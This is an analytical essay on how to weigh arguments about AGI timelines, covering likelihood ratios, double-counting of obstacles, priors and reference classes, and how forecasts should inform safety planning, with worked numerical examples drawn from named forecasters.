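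Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to be near or far, then learns that brains have some feature that AI lacks. The first AGI will probably still differ from the brain in many ways, so the forecaster would expect to find a missing feature with probability 0.95 if AGI is near and 1.0 if it is far. The discovery therefore raises the chance that AGI is far from 50% to 1.0 / (1.0 + 0.95), or about 51%.

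The change is much bigger if AGI requires the missing ability and larger models haven't supplied it. These are roughly Kokotajlo's two conditions for a good argument from complexity. Researchers sometimes overcome such obstacles quickly, so one might remain even a few years before AGI. If the probability of seeing such an obstacle is 0.4 when AGI is near and 0.9 when it is far, the chance that AGI is far rises from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4), or 69%.

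Often nobody knows whether AGI needs the ability. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 forecast, Kokotajlo named continual learning and data efficiency as the two limitations he found most plausible, but he wasn't sure AI needed either one to automate AI research. A company might make up for inefficient learning by pooling the experience of all its agents. If AGI doesn't need the ability, the probability that today's AI lacks it is the same whether AGI is near or far, say 0.9. A forecaster who thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI needs it should average 0.4 and 0.9, which gives a 0.65 probability that today's AI would lack the ability if AGI is near.

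| What AI lacks | Probability if AGI is near | Probability if AGI is far | Chance that AGI is far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some feature of the brain | 0.95 | 1.0 | 51% |
| An ability AGI may need (50% chance), which scaling hasn't supplied | 0.65 | 0.9 | 58% |
| An ability AGI certainly needs, which scaling hasn't supplied | 0.4 | 0.9 | 69% |

These numbers also determine how the forecaster should update if researchers overcome the obstacle. In the last row, the probability that they would already have done so is 0.6 if AGI is near and 0.1 if it is far, so learning that they had would cut the chance that AGI is far from 50% to 14%. A sceptic who discounts short timelines heavily while an obstacle remains has to update even more in the other direction when researchers overcome it.

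Some arguments have a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi calls it "completely baseless" to say that AI will probably become smarter than people by 2030. She argues that nobody can say what operations a machine would have to carry out to build a smarter machine, since anyone who knew would have built one already. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that this "proves too much". He quotes the writer Nassim Taleb, who pointed out that anyone able to predict the wheel in detail would already know how to make one. People can never fully describe an invention before it exists, whether it is a year or a century away. Hattiangadi's point counts against anyone who claims to know how to build such a machine, but most forecasters with short timelines rely on trends.

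### When scaling may or may not be enough

When weighing whether AGI is near or far, it helps to ask why it might be far. Sarma and colleagues group forecasters by what they think AI still needs. Those who think current methods need only incremental improvements tend to expect AGI between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. Those who think AI needs some targeted innovations tend to expect it between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, and those who think deep learning will hit fundamental limits tend to expect it in the 2050s or later. Many researchers hold a mixture of these views, and a forecast can also combine them.

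Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of AGI within five years is 50% if scaling up current methods is enough and 10% if an important idea is missing. A forecaster who puts 40% on a missing idea gets 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10%, or 34%. If an argument from complexity changes their mind on this main issue, so that they put 60% on a missing idea, the forecast falls by only eight points, to 26%.

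To move from 40% to 60% confidence that an idea is missing, the forecaster needs evidence that is 2.25 times as probable if an idea is missing as if scaling is enough. In the last row of the table, evidence with the same ratio lowered the chance of AGI within five years from 50% to 31%. It has less effect in the mixture because AGI can take more than five years even if scaling is enough, and can occasionally arrive sooner even if an idea is missing. The evidence is therefore only about 1.5 times as probable if AGI is far as if it is near, so people who treat "AI is missing something" and "AGI is far away" as the same claim will discount short timelines too much.

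### Counting the same difficulty twice

A forecast may already include a discount for hidden difficulty, so it's worth checking before applying another. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's model, with Lifland's settings, gave late 2030 as the median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers. Lifland moved his own median to mid-2032, making the wait about a third longer, mostly because the model might have unknown flaws and because AI might run short of data. A reader who adds another third for "unknown difficulties" counts the same worry twice and gets a date in the second half of 2034.

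Lifland allowed less for unknown flaws in the group's new model than in its previous one, because he and his colleagues had tested the new one more thoroughly. It makes sense to discount a quick extrapolation from one graph more than a model whose makers have spent months looking for mistakes.

Kokotajlo instead kept his median where it was and widened the same model's forecast in both directions, giving a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI even in 2050. This allowed for his own ignorance, but not for difficulties that cause delays more often than they save time. Good evidence of such difficulties could still justify later dates.

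Sceptics can also count one obstacle several times under different names. An AI that can't learn on the job will seem to lack long-term memory, to need the same instructions every morning and to do worse in an office than on a test. If a forecaster starts from even odds and treats these three complaints as separate facts, each 2.25 times as likely if AGI is far off as if it is near, the chance that AGI is far off rises to 92%. If all three have one cause, the chance should rise only to 69%.

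Most cases fall in between, so the forecaster should estimate how likely the second complaint is, given the first, both if AGI is near and if it is far. If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.9, the second complaint raises the chance that AGI is far only from 69% to 72%. Evidence for short timelines needs the same check, because a single better model can break records on a dozen benchmarks in a week.

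### Correcting in one direction only

AI pioneers expected AGI too early, while many recent forecasts expected AI's abilities to arrive later than they did. Correcting for only one of these errors lets a forecaster keep the view they started with.

Factors that a model leaves out can also make its forecast either too short or too long. When Lifland considered how long the step from automated coding to superintelligence would take, he thought unknown flaws in the model would, on balance, make its forecast too short. But the model also left out AI's help with designing and making chips, which he thought mattered more. He therefore raised the chance that the step takes less than three years from 43% to 60%.

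Tadepalli accuses people with short timelines of updating on recent evidence in a "suspiciously asymmetric" way. Some of them wrote that METR's report on Anthropic had made them feel physically ill. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, also worries that some people are overreacting, but he thinks many of them are making changes they should have made months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving, so METR's findings shouldn't have come as such a shock.

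Mowshowitz's complaint fits a general rule that people shouldn't be able to predict which way their own forecasts will move. If someone says 30% today and thinks they are equally likely to say 30% or 40% next month, they should say 35% now. Kokotajlo broke this rule in December 2025, when he wrote that he had some private information and expected his next revision to be toward somewhat shorter timelines. If he expected to move his dates earlier, he had a reason to do so at once. He did move them earlier by April, but Kokotajlo and colleagues gave public reasons for the change, so the private information may have had little to do with it.

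The rule applies to sceptics too. A sceptic who has moved their date for AGI earlier every year for five years should suspect that their current date is still too late, unless they can explain why the surprises will stop.

### Corrections that belong to another milestone

Mowshowitz lists several things that people mean by "timelines", including the time until AI has some ability, until it changes the physical world, and until people can no longer alter the outcome. A good reason to expect one of these later may not apply to another. For example, in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects AI to be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run huge networks of chips. He thinks this will make experiments much easier but won't make the models very different in nature. Anyone who finds this convincing has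 reason to move their date for ASI later, but not their date for automated engineering.

Good news needs the same care. Suppose a report raises the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028 from 20% to 50%, and that such a researcher would have a 40% chance of leading to ASI within two years. The chance of ASI by the end of 2030 through this route should then rise from 8% to 20%, an increase of 12 points compared with 30 for the first forecast.

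Forecasts also come with different conditions. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown in their November forecast. A reader who gives the milestone a 50% chance on that assumption, but sees a 20% chance of a pause long enough to prevent it, should put the overall chance at 40%. This reduction is legitimate, but it isn't a discount for the complexity of AGI.

### Responsible scepticism and the choice of prior

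In November 2026 Williams described a position he calls "responsible AI scepticism". A responsible sceptic accepts that AI is improving quickly and doesn't dismiss it as fancy autocomplete. The sceptic also doesn't confidently predict that progress is about to stop, or assume that human abilities depend on something mysterious that machines could never reproduce. Williams is sympathetic to this position.

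Williams starts from the general prior that "crazy things rarely happen", so he thinks people who predict the largest and fastest transformation in history within a few years need extraordinary evidence. However, he knows of no knockdown argument against them, and he thinks they would be right about the direction even if the best objections hold. He also thinks the possibility that they are right about the rest should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

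This scepticism is easier to defend than most arguments from complexity, because it doesn't depend on AI failing at any particular task. Its weakness is that the conclusion depends so heavily on the prior. Suppose three people agree that the evidence from 2026 is 20 times as probable if AGI is near as if it is far. They disagree only about how likely AGI within five years was before that evidence.

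| Prior for AGI within five years | After evidence with a ratio of 20 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 17% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 20% | 83% |

The three could argue about benchmarks for a year without getting any closer to agreement. Sarma and colleagues describe the same problem in models based on computing power, where people who start with different beliefs about the brain may not change their views much in response to the calculations.

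A prior usually comes from a reference class, and AI belongs to many. One is predictions that the world is about to be transformed, nearly all of which were wrong. Another is steady technological trends, for which the AI Futures Project suggests the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long as it has lasted already. METR traces the growth in time horizons back to 2019, so by that rule it should continue into the early 2030s.

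People looking at the same number can still disagree about which reference class AI belongs to. In late 2025 the leading AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year, and their revenue was growing roughly fourfold annually. The AI Futures Project calculated that, if this growth continued, their revenue would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Its forecasters acknowledged that the calculation was somewhat silly, because every earlier fast-growing technology sector had eventually levelled off. But they still gave it some weight, because AI could in principle do everything and so might be an exception. A sceptic puts AI in the class of fast-growing industries, while someone with short timelines says that class has never contained anything like AI. Data about railways or smartphones can't settle which of them is right.

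Williams's prior seems most reasonable when applied to the claim that superintelligence would transform the world almost at once, since earlier technologies took decades to spread. It has less force against AGI itself, because AI that could do nearly all cognitive work could exist for some time before daily life changed much.

A strong prior against short timelines already includes some of the argument from complexity. Sudden transformations are rare partly because difficult things usually take longer than people hope. A sceptic who starts at a 1% chance for that reason, and then goes lower because intelligence is complex, has counted some of the same difficulty twice.

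### What to believe and how to prepare

Caution can push a forecast in either direction. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he should "err on the side of caution", by which he meant leaning toward somewhat longer timelines. Someone responsible for making AI safe would normally mean planning for an early date. Both kinds of caution are reasonable, but only if people keep them separate. A probability should be as accurate as possible, and people should account for the consequences of being wrong when they decide what to do.

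*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* makes a similar distinction about AI risk in general. Its writer, a philosopher, often can't tell whether colleagues who confidently dismiss the risk think it is negligible or think people should ignore it even though it isn't. The dispute about timelines has the same ambiguity. An argument from complexity supports the claim that AGI is probably more than five years away, but not the claim that nobody needs to plan for AGI arriving sooner.

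A discount matters when it changes a decision. Suppose a safety programme costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of harm if AGI arrives within five years, but would achieve nothing otherwise. The programme is worth paying for if the chance of AGI in that time is above 5%, so lowering the chance from 34% to 26%, as in the mixture above, doesn't change the decision. A more drastic measure that would prevent the same harm for $6 billion is worth paying for only if the chance is above 30%, so the same discount would rule it out.

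Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree in much this way. Dwarkesh Patel interviewed them together on his podcast in November (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They agreed that this wasn't a huge difference and that the world needs a serious plan in either case. They differed more over drastic measures. Kokotajlo thinks people will probably lose control of AI unless the companies slow down substantially, while Erdil thinks it is too early to pause.

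Erdil's forecasts also show how little we can infer about the next few years from a median. His median for full automation is 2040, about five years earlier than the one he gave in April 2025. Someone who heard only that date might conclude that he sees no urgency, even though he gives roughly a one-in-five chance to something extraordinary within about two years.

Early dates can remain plausible even if a forecast proves too fast. *AI 2027* depicted AI progressing from automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that, at 65% of the scenario's pace, this step would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further, but the adjustment for pace alone would have given a government only another year or two.

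Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thinks a good plan has to work whether or not that happens. A plan could fail completely if it assumes more time, or if it relies on the 2027 date with no fallback. Sarma and colleagues compare this to defence planning, in which officials prepare for an invasion of Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They recommend choosing in advance what evidence would trigger a change of plan. Their examples are AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that largely automates more than half of AI research. On METR's tests, AI is already fairly close to the first, although in real work agents still manage only much shorter tasks.

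The comparison with defence has limits, because preparation for AGI can also be wasteful or come too late. Sarma and colleagues point out that if the shortest credible timelines are right, many of the institutions and research programmes they recommend won't be ready in time. Those slower investments are useful mainly if AGI takes ten years or more, so someone who accepts a discount for complexity should put more money into them. The remaining chance of AGI within five years is a reason to also fund measures that work quickly.
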